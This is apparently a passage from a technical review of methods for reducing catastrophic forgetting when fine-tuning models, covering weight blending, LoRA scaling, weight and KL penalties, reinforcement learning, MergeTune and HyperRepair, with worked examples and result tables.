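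Hao and colleagues measured retained knowledge with MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Commonsense-QA, which tests everyday knowledge. They plotted each against MT-Bench for Llama-3-8B, using many values of α and several seeds. Fine-tuned models with high MT-Bench scores had lost more of this knowledge. Blends, especially those with α above 0.5, scored well on all three tests. All these blends came from L2-SP models, so the plots don't show whether blending after training with a penalty toward zero would preserve as much knowledge.

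Training for longer hurt performance even on the downstream task, as MT-Bench scores fell quickly after further passes over the data. Hao and colleagues call this overadaptation and offer a theory of why blending helps with it.

### The theory of overadaptation

The theory replaces the language model with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. There are more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Fine-tuning without a penalty fits every new example exactly, including any errors in the labels, and changes the original weights as little as possible to do so.

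Moving further from the original model reduces bias, the error from learning too little of what is different about the new task, but increases variance, the error from fitting noise in the new labels. The original model has high bias on the new task and the fine-tuned model has high variance, so a model between them can have lower error than either.

A single weight is enough to show this. Let ζ be the average squared difference between the values that the old and new tasks need, and let v be the variance that noisy labels add to the fine-tuned value. Assume that the original value is exactly right for the old task. If the model moves a fraction f of the way from the original value to the fine-tuned one, the expected errors are

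new-task error = (1−f)²ζ + f²v

old-task error = f²(ζ + v)

With ζ = 1 and v = 0.25, this gives:

| Fraction moved, f | New-task error | Old-task error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

Error on the new task is lowest at f = ζ/(ζ + v), which is 0.8 here, so undoing a fifth of the change improves even the new task. The sum of the errors is lowest at half that value, f = 0.4.

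With one weight, a penalty and a blend can each reach any f, but with several weights they can give different results. Suppose the training data determine a second weight much more precisely, so that its v is only 0.01. The best fractions for the new task are then 0.8 and 0.99. L2-SP produces exactly these when λ is right, so blending afterwards can't improve performance on the new task any further. The paper's theorem guarantees a gain from blending on the new task only when the penalty is weaker than a certain threshold, which in this simplified picture is the best value of λ. In the simulation that shows the gain, Hao and colleagues used a very small λ of 10⁻⁷ to imitate a user who can't find the best one. The best value in their other simulation was 10⁻⁴.

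For the two tasks together, the best fractions are 0.4 for the first weight and 0.495 for the second. An equal blend of the original model and the model trained with a well-chosen penalty gives both. No single λ can do this without blending, because a penalty strong enough to give 0.4 for the first weight would still give 0.94 for the second. In this theory, the penalty keeps noise out and the blend sets the trade-off between the old task and the new one, which is a good reason to use both.

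The theory assumes two conditions that suit blending, which real fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to meet. First, in every direction where the new task's inputs vary, the old task's inputs vary by the same amount, which is the case where blending was ideal for the bowl-shaped losses. Second, the new inputs don't vary in any other direction, so fine-tuning leaves the weights there unchanged and preserves any knowledge they hold.

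The theory also treats the features as fixed, so a penalty on feature drift would have no effect, and the experiments don't include one. The paper's claim that blending works better than regularisation therefore applies only to penalties on weights.

Anyone who wants to use the paper's formula for the L2-SP solution should correct it first. If X and Y are the new inputs and labels, the printed loss has its minimum at

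θ = θ0 + Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Y − Xθ0)

The paper's version leaves out the first θ0, so a very strong penalty would send the weights to zero instead of back to the original model. It also has nλ, where n is the number of examples, instead of λ. The printed loss divides both the squared errors and the penalty by n, and nλ would be right if the loss divided only the squared errors. The error formulas later in the paper match the version with θ0, so the omission looks like a typo rather than a flaw in the proof.

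### Larger changes to the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people prefer. It can also weaken the model's other abilities, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Hao and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), as evidence that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF is competitive with other ways of reducing this tax. Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit to the diversity of the two models' features, much as Wortsman and colleagues pointed to differences between their two models' errors.

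Harmon and colleagues had far less success. They took three published models of about seven billion weights each and blended each one with the checkpoint it had started from. One was Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on a huge amount of extra code, and the others were two reasoning models, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3. They compared each blend with the fine-tuned model question by question. Even a small share of the original weights made the results worse for Qwen2.5-Coder and severely worse for OpenThinker3. The OpenThinker blend gained slightly overall but lost a moderate number of answers that the fine-tuned model had got right. Harmon and colleagues conclude that blending does not yet reliably reduce forgetting.

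They suggest that the weights of these models had drifted further apart than is usual in studies of merging. This would fit the difference from Hao and colleagues, who fine-tuned for one pass at a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on a web-scale collection. This is only a hypothesis, and three models are too few to establish how much training is too much. A user can check a given model with little compute by scoring a blend at α = 0.9. If this small step back toward the original lowers the score, there is little point in relying on blending for that model.

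Such models may also forget less than the older literature suggests. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting, and larger models usually forgot less. Instruction tuning and reasoning training did the most harm to knowledge of culture and facts. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on a narrow set of coding problems, forgot a lot in every category. Part of that loss came from the answer format, because when the options were numbers, these models gave the number instead of the required letter.

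### Scaling a LoRA adapter

With LoRA, the fine-tuned version of a weight matrix W0 is W0 + BA, where B and A are the two small trained matrices. Blending it with the original gives

(1−α)W0 + α(W0 + BA) = W0 + αBA

The original weights cancel out, so blending a LoRA model just means multiplying its adapter by α. There is no need to average two large files, and a user can change α whenever the model loads. The multiplication must apply to the product: scaling both B and A by 0.5 would scale the adapter by 0.25. (Many LoRA programs also have a training setting called alpha, which is a different quantity.)

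Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, used this to study methods that train only a small number of weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions in either mathematics or medicine. They measured retained knowledge by averaging scores on following instructions, factual questions and hard reasoning problems. One of the methods, orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), rotates the original weight matrices instead of adding to them, so blending scales down the rotation.

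| Method | Maths | General, after maths | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.6 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 36.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 35.5 |
| OFT | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| OFT, α = 0.8 | 46.9 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| OFT, α = 0.4 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 48.2 |

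LoRA protected general ability poorly here, despite its reputation for forgetting little. After medical training, the two LoRA models had lost about 11 points of general ability, nearly as much as with full fine-tuning, and had gained only two or three points in medicine.

Huang, Peng and colleagues scaled the adapters back using nine values of α. At an α of 0.2 to 0.3, many methods, including LoRA variants, kept almost all of their accuracy on the new subject and recovered much of their general ability. The exact scores in the table are for OFT, and its blend at an α of 0.4 beat both the original and the fine-tuned model in every column. The maths differences of a point or less deserve some caution, because one of the three maths tests is a competition paper with 30 problems, and one extra solution moves the maths average by about a point.

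A later version of *PEFT-Arena* describes this overshoot as common, with the last checkpoint often past the best balance between new and old abilities. Stopping earlier doesn't seem to be a substitute for blending, because general ability tended to fall during training before accuracy on the new subject rose. Along the straight line from the original weights to the final ones, accuracy rose before general ability fell, so a blend could have most of the gain with little of the loss.

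Huang, Peng and colleagues also tried rescaling the rotation in each layer separately, because the later layers had rotated much more than the early ones. Two simple rules for doing this scored 47.2 and 47.8 in maths and 50.0 and 49.8 in medicine, with slightly less general ability than the uniform blend at 0.4. These rules avoid the search for α. As with the learned radii in TPGM, treating the layers differently improved little on a well-chosen single value.

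Hao and colleagues found that scaling back a LoRA adapter on Llama-3-8B raised its MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99. Scores on the retention tests hardly changed, going from 73.71% to 73.87% on Commonsense-QA and from 65.29% to 65.31% on MMLU. The paper doesn't list the original model's scores beside these, so it is unclear how much LoRA fine-tuning had made the model forget.

### Blending, a penalty and LoRA on eight tasks

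The widest comparison on language models is by Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on eight tasks, including reading comprehension, medical questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their general score is the average of results on MMLU, a Chinese exam set, school maths problems and short programming tasks. Their weight penalty sums the absolute differences from the original weights (an L1 penalty), whereas L2-SP sums the squared differences.

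These are the averages over the eight tasks for Llama3-8B:

| Method | Downstream score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0 | 61.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6 | 21.6 |
| L1 penalty toward the original weights | 76.3 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.3 | 44.2 |
| LoRA | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 81.5 | 61.2 |

WiSE-FT kept nearly all of the downstream gain but lost 17 points of general ability, while the penalty lost only five points but gave up a third of the gain. These results don't show that either method is better, because Huang, Cheng and Wang used one penalty strength throughout and give no α for WiSE-FT, so we have only one point on each method's trade-off curve. The blends behaved as if α were close to 1. After fine-tuning on WikiQA, a question-answering task, the blend's general score was 12.6%, compared with 12.4% for the unblended model. A smaller α might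 have done much better.

LoRA beat the L1 penalty on both averages. It also forgot far less here than in *PEFT-Arena*. The two studies used different training data and tests, so neither result reliably predicts how much LoRA will forget on a new task.

The method that Huang, Cheng and Wang propose starts from a fully fine-tuned model and puts 90% of the weights back to their original values. It gives each weight a score and keeps the changes to the highest-scoring tenth:

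score = |change| × (1 − average size / original size)

"Size" means absolute value, and the average is over the original weights in the same matrix. Suppose the average size is 0.02 and two weights have each changed by 0.001. A weight that started at 0.04 scores 0.0005, and one that started at 0.01 scores −0.001. The rule favours large changes to weights that were already large. It can also be seen as a blend in which every weight has its own α, either 0 or 1.

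The choice of which weights to restore greatly affects the general score. On WikiQA, simply keeping the largest tenth of the changes gave a general score of 12.9%, while the new rule gave 62.9%. Both had a downstream score of 96.4%.

The drops in score after full fine-tuning look almost too large to be explained by lost knowledge. After training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Llama3-8B scored 25.5% on MMLU, which is about chance with four options, and solved none of the programming problems. After three passes over training data with very short answers, the model may keep giving such answers to any question. Scores with worked examples in the prompt would help to check this, but the study doesn't report them.

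### Blending checkpoints for reasoning

Fine-tuning can also make a model's outputs less varied on the task it is learning. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering and choose words partly at random, so they can produce different attempts at the same question. Some systems generate many attempts and pick one by majority vote or with a separate scoring model, which works only if at least one attempt reaches the right answer.

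Pass@1 is the probability ρ that a single attempt at a problem is correct. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts is:

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves one and never the other. Both average 50% on Pass@1. On Pass@4, the first model scores 94%, while the second still scores 50%.

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce a model that gets a given problem right either nearly every time or hardly ever. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found this with small Gemma and Qwen models on school maths problems. Pass@1 kept rising over ten passes through the data, but Pass@K for larger K peaked early and then fell. The models had come to put most of their probability on one answer, so their attempts at each problem became more and more alike.

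Their remedy is to blend an early and a late checkpoint equally. The early one usually comes from the end of the first pass through the training data, so it has already learned something about the task, unlike the original model that WiSE-FT would use. With blending, both Pass@1 and Pass@K rose throughout training. On a harder set of maths problems, the blended Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the final checkpoint when a vote or a scoring model picked among many attempts.

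Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, also produces more varied attempts. This improved Pass@K but made the average attempt worse, and it never matched the Pass@K of the final blend. Blending also worked with a larger model and broader data. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes over maths, science and coding problems, then blended the result with the checkpoint from the third pass, which improved both measures on competition problems.

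Blending two fine-tuned checkpoints here recovers variety in the model's answers to the kind of problem it was fine-tuned on. Dang and colleagues did not test unrelated abilities, so their results are not evidence that this blend would protect, say, medical knowledge. A user who wants that protection has more reason to blend the fine-tuned model with the original.

### Penalising changes in the outputs

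A language model's output is a set of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The output penalties described earlier usually compare the two models' probabilities by their KL divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p comes from the original model and q from the current one. If the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the current model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.085. Swapping p and q changes it to 0.092. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

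The penalty also needs data on which to compare the models. LDIFS uses the downstream images, but with language models it is easy to use other text, either from a public collection or generated by the original model. Marek and colleagues add such replay text to the fine-tuning loss in two ways. Ordinary replay trains the model to predict the next token. The KL version trains it to match the original model's probabilities at every position.

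When the original model has written the text, ordinary replay and the KL penalty push the weights in the same direction on average, but the KL penalty is less noisy. In the example above, the KL penalty uses all three probabilities every time, while ordinary replay would use one sampled token at a time, which in a tenth of cases would be the least likely of the three.

Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, with a penalty strength λ of 10. In their plots, the model forgot least with the KL penalty, whether the replay text was real or self-generated, and slightly more with ordinary replay. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

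The difference was much larger when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. They measured retained knowledge by average accuracy on three sets of science and general knowledge questions. Meta has not published Llama's training data, so in its place they tried text that Llama had generated and the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both. Ordinary replay on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay.

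Marek and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary replay on another model's text trains Llama to imitate that text, which is one more thing to learn. The KL penalty only keeps Llama's predictions on the text close to what they were before fine-tuning. Someone without the original training data should therefore prefer the KL version, or at least be careful about where the replay text comes from.

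Instruction-tuned models normally reply to a request, but it is hard to write requests that cover everything a model knows. To have Llama write its own replay text, Marek and colleagues therefore gave it only the marker that signals the start of a document. It produced abstracts, stories and code much like pretraining data.

No penalty can help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of six million weights on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight had to trade one language for the other. Across their tests, a strong KL penalty kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target on the new data. This may matter in practice because some current models train on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, but most of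 these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights.

Replay with a KL penalty is probably the closest equivalent in language models to a feature penalty that works well. Its one clear advantage over LDIFS is that it checks the model on text unlike the downstream data, where accidental damage would otherwise go unnoticed. None of these studies compares the two at equal downstream accuracy.

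### KL divergence and reinforcement learning

In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, KL divergence between the two models' outputs on the downstream data predicted forgetting better than changes in weights or activations did. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, or 93% with the order of the models swapped. The total difference in output probabilities explained 80%, and the squared distance between those probabilities explained 56%.

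Shenfeld and colleagues asked why reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct by both methods on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each, and plotted the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on six unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with ordinary fine-tuning, most sharply in maths. The reinforcement learning runs had no explicit KL penalty.

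The digit task shows where the difference comes from, because any digit with the same parity as the one pictured counts as correct. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the original model gives 60% to "4", 10% to "2" and 30% to "9". The nearest fully correct model drops the "9" and keeps the other two in proportion, at 86% and 14%. Its divergence from the original, KL(new ‖ original), is 0.36. A model that always answers "2" is just as correct, but its divergence is 2.30. Reinforcement learning tends to move toward the first model because it strengthens correct answers that the original already gives, while ordinary fine-tuning moves toward whichever answers the labels specify.

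Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the idea by changing the labels. They worked out which fully correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs and used them for ordinary fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from a very small network.

Reinforcement learning appears to preserve more knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning because it trains on the model's own answers, rather than because it learns from wrong ones. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers kept as much as full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from wrong answers, but took its examples from elsewhere, forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who can check answers could therefore get some of the benefit by sampling from the model as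 it trains and fine-tuning on the answers that pass.

Other studies also suggest that forgetting depends on the training method. In *PEFT-Arena*, maths training by reinforcement learning on all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B raised the maths score by 12.3 points and general ability by 1.7, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered general ability by 12.7. *Retaining by Doing* reports that ordinary fine-tuning forgets less when its examples come from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the same.

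KL divergence tracked forgetting less closely in language models than in the digit experiment (see the section on weight penalties). A user can still compute it on a few hundred downstream examples as an early warning, but a low value doesn't replace testing the model's old abilities.

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty can also preserve variety in a model's answers. Dang and colleagues prove, for a simplified problem with several equally good answers, that training without the penalty leaves the model giving only one of them, while training with it keeps the good answers in their original proportions. The penalty can't restore variety lost before it was applied, so a model that has narrowed during ordinary fine-tuning needs repair first. Dang and colleagues got better results from reinforcement learning when they started it from a blended checkpoint.

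## Setting the strength, counting the cost and combining methods

Every method so far has a strength to set, α for a blend or λ for a penalty. Accuracy on downstream validation data isn't enough to choose this value, because that accuracy doesn't measure what else the model has kept. For example, the two ordinary fine-tuning runs at different learning rates differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to eight points under distribution shift.

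Blends have the same problem, because downstream accuracy usually rises and then falls as α grows, so two very different blends can tie. In the ViT-B/16 sweep by Wortsman and colleagues, the blends at α = 0.5 and α = 0.95 both score 81.7% on ImageNet, but 63.0% and 55.3% under distribution shift. On the larger CLIP model, a blend at α = 0.4 ties with the fully fine-tuned model at 86.2% on ImageNet but scores almost nine points higher under shift.

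Choosing a penalty's strength λ by downstream validation selects the value that best limits overfitting to the downstream data, which may not be the value that best protects other knowledge. Mukhoti and colleagues chose λ = 10 for LDIFS this way and got good retention on average, but they list the choice of λ among the method's limitations. They also tested no values between 10 and 100, so a better trade-off could lie in that range.

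### A procedure for choosing

A safer procedure uses tests of general ability as well:

1. Decide how much downstream accuracy the model may lose, before looking at any retention results.
2. Pick tests that stand in for the abilities worth keeping, and divide them into one group for choosing and another for reporting.
3. Score every setting on the downstream validation data and on the first group.
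4. Discard the settings that lose too much downstream accuracy, and keep the one that does best on the first group.
5. Score that one model on the downstream test set and on the second group, and report those results.

The two groups should contain different datasets, since the aim is to find out whether a setting that protects some abilities also protects others.

The published ViT-B/16 sweep is detailed enough to try this out. Suppose we make the choice using sketches and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, and hold back the other three shifted sets.

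| Rule | α | ImageNet | Tests for choosing | Tests held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 57.7 |
| Best on ImageNet | 0.7 | 82.6 | 53.7 | 65.3 |
| Best on the tests for choosing, no loss allowed | 0.5 | 81.7 | 55.6 | 67.9 |
| Same, one-point loss allowed | 0.4 | 80.5 | 55.9 | 68.5 |

The allowed loss is relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The chosen blend scores 68.6% on the held-back sets, and no other blend in the sweep beats it. The last two rows show why it helps to look at the whole curve before accepting the full allowed loss. Going from 0.5 to 0.4 loses 1.2 points on ImageNet and gains only 0.6 on the held-back sets.

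All five shifted sets use ImageNet categories, so this is an easier case than protecting unrelated tasks. Any ability the model must not lose needs its own minimum score, separate from the average.

The penalty strength λ has no natural scale. L2-SP adds up differences over millions of weights, while LDIFS compares unit-length vectors, so λ = 10 has quite different effects in the two methods. A sensible search starts with values a factor of ten apart, then tests more values between those where downstream accuracy begins to fall.

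### What the search costs

Training on an image takes about three times as much computation as running the network on it once (a forward pass), because calculating the weight changes takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Training on all of ImageNet ten times therefore takes as much computation as 38 million forward passes. Testing 21 blends on its 50,000 validation images adds about one million forward passes, or less than 3%.

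LDIFS also runs each training image through the frozen original model, which adds about a third to the compute for each training step. Testing seven values of λ takes seven runs. On ImageNet, those runs use as much compute as about 360 million forward passes, or nine times as much as one ordinary run and its 21 blends.

The advantage is smaller when the downstream dataset is small, because testing retention then costs more than training. The EuroSAT run that Mukhoti and colleagues used costs the equivalent of only 0.7 million forward passes. Fitting and scoring linear probes on their eight other tasks means extracting features from about 374,000 images for every model tested. The totals, in millions of forward passes, are roughly as follows:

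| Search on EuroSAT | Training | Linear-probe tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending, 7 values of α | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Blending, 21 values of α | 0.7 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| LDIFS, 7 values of λ | 6.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

A fine sweep of α with full linear probes therefore takes nearly as much compute as the whole LDIFS search. It takes less compute to compare five or six blends on zero-shot tests or small samples, then run the full probes only on the best two or three.

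LDIFS needs more memory too. The features take about 98 megabytes for each of the two models, assuming 192,000 values per image, four bytes per value and a batch of 128 images. The frozen original model must also fit in memory, though it needs no space for gradients.

If every pass shows the model exactly the same images, without random cropping or flipping, the user can compute the original model's features once and save them. The features take up about 15 gigabytes for EuroSAT, and all seven runs can share the file. They would take up nearly a terabyte for ImageNet, so running the original model again is probably easier.

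Blending requires keeping both sets of weights on disk for as long as α might change. Neither a blend nor a model trained with a penalty needs extra compute or memory to run.

### Training with a penalty, then blending

The simplest combination is to fine-tune with a moderate penalty, save the result as θ1, and blend it with the original model. Beyond what the penalty itself requires, the only extra work is evaluating the blends. In the LDIFS experiments, blending reduced forgetting further for every penalty tested.

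It doesn't always help. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on ImageNet with a feature penalty computed on altered photographs. They worried that a model might learn to recognise a butterfly partly by the flowers it usually sits on. Their method replaces the patches that matter most to the label with patches from another photograph, then penalises the squared difference between the original and fine-tuned models' image features on the altered photograph. The original model no longer detects a butterfly there, so the penalty discourages the fine-tuned model from inferring one from the flowers.

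| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9 / 44.2 | 80.7 / 52.8 |
| Weight blending, α = 0.5 | 76.6 / 52.4 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| Feature penalty, unaltered photographs | 76.9 / 51.3 | not reported |
| Feature penalty, altered photographs | 77.5 / 53.1 | 82.4 / 63.3 |

Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then mean accuracy over five shifted datasets. On ViT-B/32, the penalty did about as well as an equal blend at first, and altering the photographs made it slightly better than the blend on both measures.

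When Xiao and colleagues blended this model with the original, no value of α improved both measures. Values close to 1 could raise accuracy under shift, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training had moved the weights out of the basin that ordinary fine-tuned models share with the original. Alternatively, the penalised model may already have made many of the same predictions as the original under shift, which would leave the blend fewer errors to correct. In either case, α = 0.9 and 0.95 are worth including in the sweep for a penalised model, which is better left unblended if neither helps.

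### Using a blend as a teacher

In output distillation, the model that sets the target (the teacher) need not be the original one. Xiao and colleagues used a blend to teach a new model (the student) and called the method WiSE-KD. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune CLIP in the ordinary way.
2. Blend the result equally with the original model and freeze the blend.
3. Fine-tune CLIP again from the original weights, adding a penalty for differences between its predictions and the blend's.

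With their feature penalty included, the loss in the third step is

loss = classification loss + KL divergence from the blend's predictions + 30 × feature difference on altered photographs

The student's predictions are compared with the teacher's at a temperature of 10, which means dividing all the scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities. Scores of 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball" would normally become 98% and 2%, but at this temperature they become 60% and 40%. The student therefore learns how the teacher ranks the wrong answers as well as which answer it scores highest.

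Adding the blended teacher to their feature penalty slightly improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Adding it to ordinary fine-tuning helped much more, but the result was still worse than the feature penalty alone. Neither comparison shows that distillation alone produces a better model than the blend it learns from.

The method needs two training runs, and the second also has to run the teacher on every image, so even without the feature penalty it takes more than twice the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. The feature penalty adds another pass through each model for the altered photographs, plus the work of finding the important patches. The student and the blend take the same compute to run, so an extra fraction of a point is hard to justify when the blend already exists. Distillation would make more sense if the student had a different architecture, whose weights can't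 be averaged with CLIP's, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test this.

### A different blend for each input

The best α was 0.7 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.2 to 0.3 for renditions, so any single value is a compromise. In the sweep by Wortsman and colleagues, an equal blend with ViT-B/16 scored 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% under shift. Choosing the best α for each test set would raise these scores to 82.6% and 63.9%, a gain of about 0.9 points on each. Choosing α for each image could gain more, but it would require predicting which model is more likely to be right without knowing the correct label.

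In 2024, Zhu, Cui and Zhang proposed one way to do this, called variance-reduction fine-tuning (VRF), which combines the two models' outputs instead of their weights. VRF first collects a "failure set" of training images that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. For each new image, it measures the distance to this set in feature space. The prediction comes mostly from the fine-tuned model if the image is close to the set, and mostly from the original if it is distant.

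This needs no further training, but every prediction takes more computation because, as Wang and colleagues point out, both networks must run and the program must search the failure set. In their tests on ViT-B/16, VRF scored 1.1 points higher than weight blending under shift and 0.2 lower on ImageNet. On the smaller ViT-B/32, it gained 1.6 points under shift with no real change on ImageNet. It is unclear whether these gains would survive a better choice of α for the blend, and the same question applies to the next method.

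### Continuing training after a blend

MergeTune, the method of Wang and colleagues, is for someone who already has a fine-tuned model and wants to restore what it lost. It trains a third set of weights, w, which should have a low-loss straight path to both the original model θ0 and the fine-tuned model θ1:

1. Set w to a blend of θ0 and θ1.
2. For each batch of downstream data, compute the loss of w.
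3. Compute the loss of several blends of w and θ1 on the same batch.
4. Add a penalty on the squared distance between w and θ0, and update only w.

The full loss is

loss = L(w) + λ‖w − θ0‖² + β × average of L(θ1 + a(w − θ1))

Here L is the downstream loss, and the average is over a few values of a between 0 and 1. Computing a similar term for the path to θ0 would require CLIP's pretraining data, so Wang and colleagues assume that the pretraining loss rises quadratically from θ0 at the same rate in every direction. This reduces the term to L2-SP.

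These are their results for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column gives a plain blend's accuracy under distribution shift at the same ImageNet accuracy, interpolated between neighbouring values of α in the sweep by Wortsman and colleagues.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean over five shifts | Plain blend from the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight blending | 82.5 | 60.6 | 61.6 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
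| MergeTune | 82.3 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| MergeTune, then blending | 82.2 | 62.9 | 62.4 |

MergeTune is 1.7 points better under distribution shift than the single blend that Wang and colleagues tested. It is level with the sweep, while VRF is slightly behind it. Only MergeTune followed by blending beats the sweep, by about half a point. The sweep comes from separate training runs, but the fine-tuned models in the two studies had almost identical scores, so the comparison seems reasonable.

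The evidence for MergeTune is stronger on ViT-B/32. It scored 77.8% on ImageNet and 52.7% under shift, compared with 77.6% and 50.4% for the blend in the MergeTune paper. Xiao and colleagues' equal blend, with the same architecture, scored 76.6% and 52.4%, so MergeTune beat both blends on both measures. Measuring the size of its advantage would require a full sweep of blending ratios.

Wang and colleagues also used MergeTune to repair models trained with CoOp, a method that leaves CLIP's own weights alone and learns a few vectors that go into CLIP's captions. The CoOp models had trained on only some of the categories in each of 11 datasets. MergeTune raised accuracy on the remaining categories from 63.2% to 74.0%, close to the original CLIP's 74.2%, and lowered it on the training categories from 82.7% to 80.8%. KgCoOp, a version of CoOp with a penalty from the start, scored 73.6% on the remaining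 categories and 80.7% on the training categories, so the repair did about as well as the penalty. These tests don't include plain blending.

When learning caption vectors, MergeTune took about three times as long as KgCoOp with five points on the path, and about five times as long with ten. When fine-tuning the whole network, each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so using five points could take as much compute as five ordinary fine-tuning runs. It makes sense to sweep α first and try MergeTune only if no blend is good enough.

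### Repairing a language model without its training data

MergeTune needs the downstream data, which someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model may not have. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and attach a small side network. This network reads the model's internal activations and adds a correction to the last ones, just before the model scores the possible next tokens:

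corrected activations = fine-tuned activations + gate × correction

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. It should be close to 1 for general questions and close to 0 for prompts from the fine-tuning domain. If it falls below 0.1, the program sets it to 0, and the output is exactly the fine-tuned model's. Blending cannot be turned off for particular prompts, because it applies the same weights to all of them.

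A further network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights, so a new model needs no training of its own:

1. Fine-tune the same original model separately on nine different domains.
2. Train a side network for each of the nine, using labelled general questions and unlabelled prompts from the domain.
3. Train the hypernetwork to produce suitable side networks from a "fingerprint" of each model, which records how its average activations on 150 general prompts differ from the original model's.
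4. For a new fine-tuned model, compute the fingerprint and generate the side network.

Tang and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned with LoRA for three domains the hypernetwork had not seen: classifying contract clauses, recognising requests to a voice assistant, and answering questions about a passage that require calculation. They measured general ability on 15 benchmarks. The table gives averages over the three models and shows two of the benchmarks individually, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU. It also includes forgetting-aware pruning, the method that resets 90% of the weights to their original values.

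| Model | Qwen, all 15 | Qwen, science | Qwen, MMLU | Llama, all 15 | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3 | 51.4 | 71.8 | 57.1 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 54.0 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 57.0 | 54.4 | 65.9 | 46.6 | 30.3 |
| HyperRepair | 61.2 | 63.8 | 64.7 | 51.2 | 31.7 |

Across both model families, HyperRepair reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on their own domains. Leaving the correction on for every prompt raised the general score further but lowered the domain score, so the gate seems to protect the new skill.

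The 93.4% figure overstates how much old knowledge came back. The repaired Qwen models beat the original by 12 points on the science questions, which can't be recovery. The side networks and the hypernetwork had been trained on the training sets of nearly all these benchmarks, so they could learn those tasks directly. These gains offset remaining losses on other benchmarks. On MMLU, the repaired Llama models are only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing, and on Qwen the pruning method recovered slightly more than the repair did. A fairer test would use benchmarks not used to train the repair.

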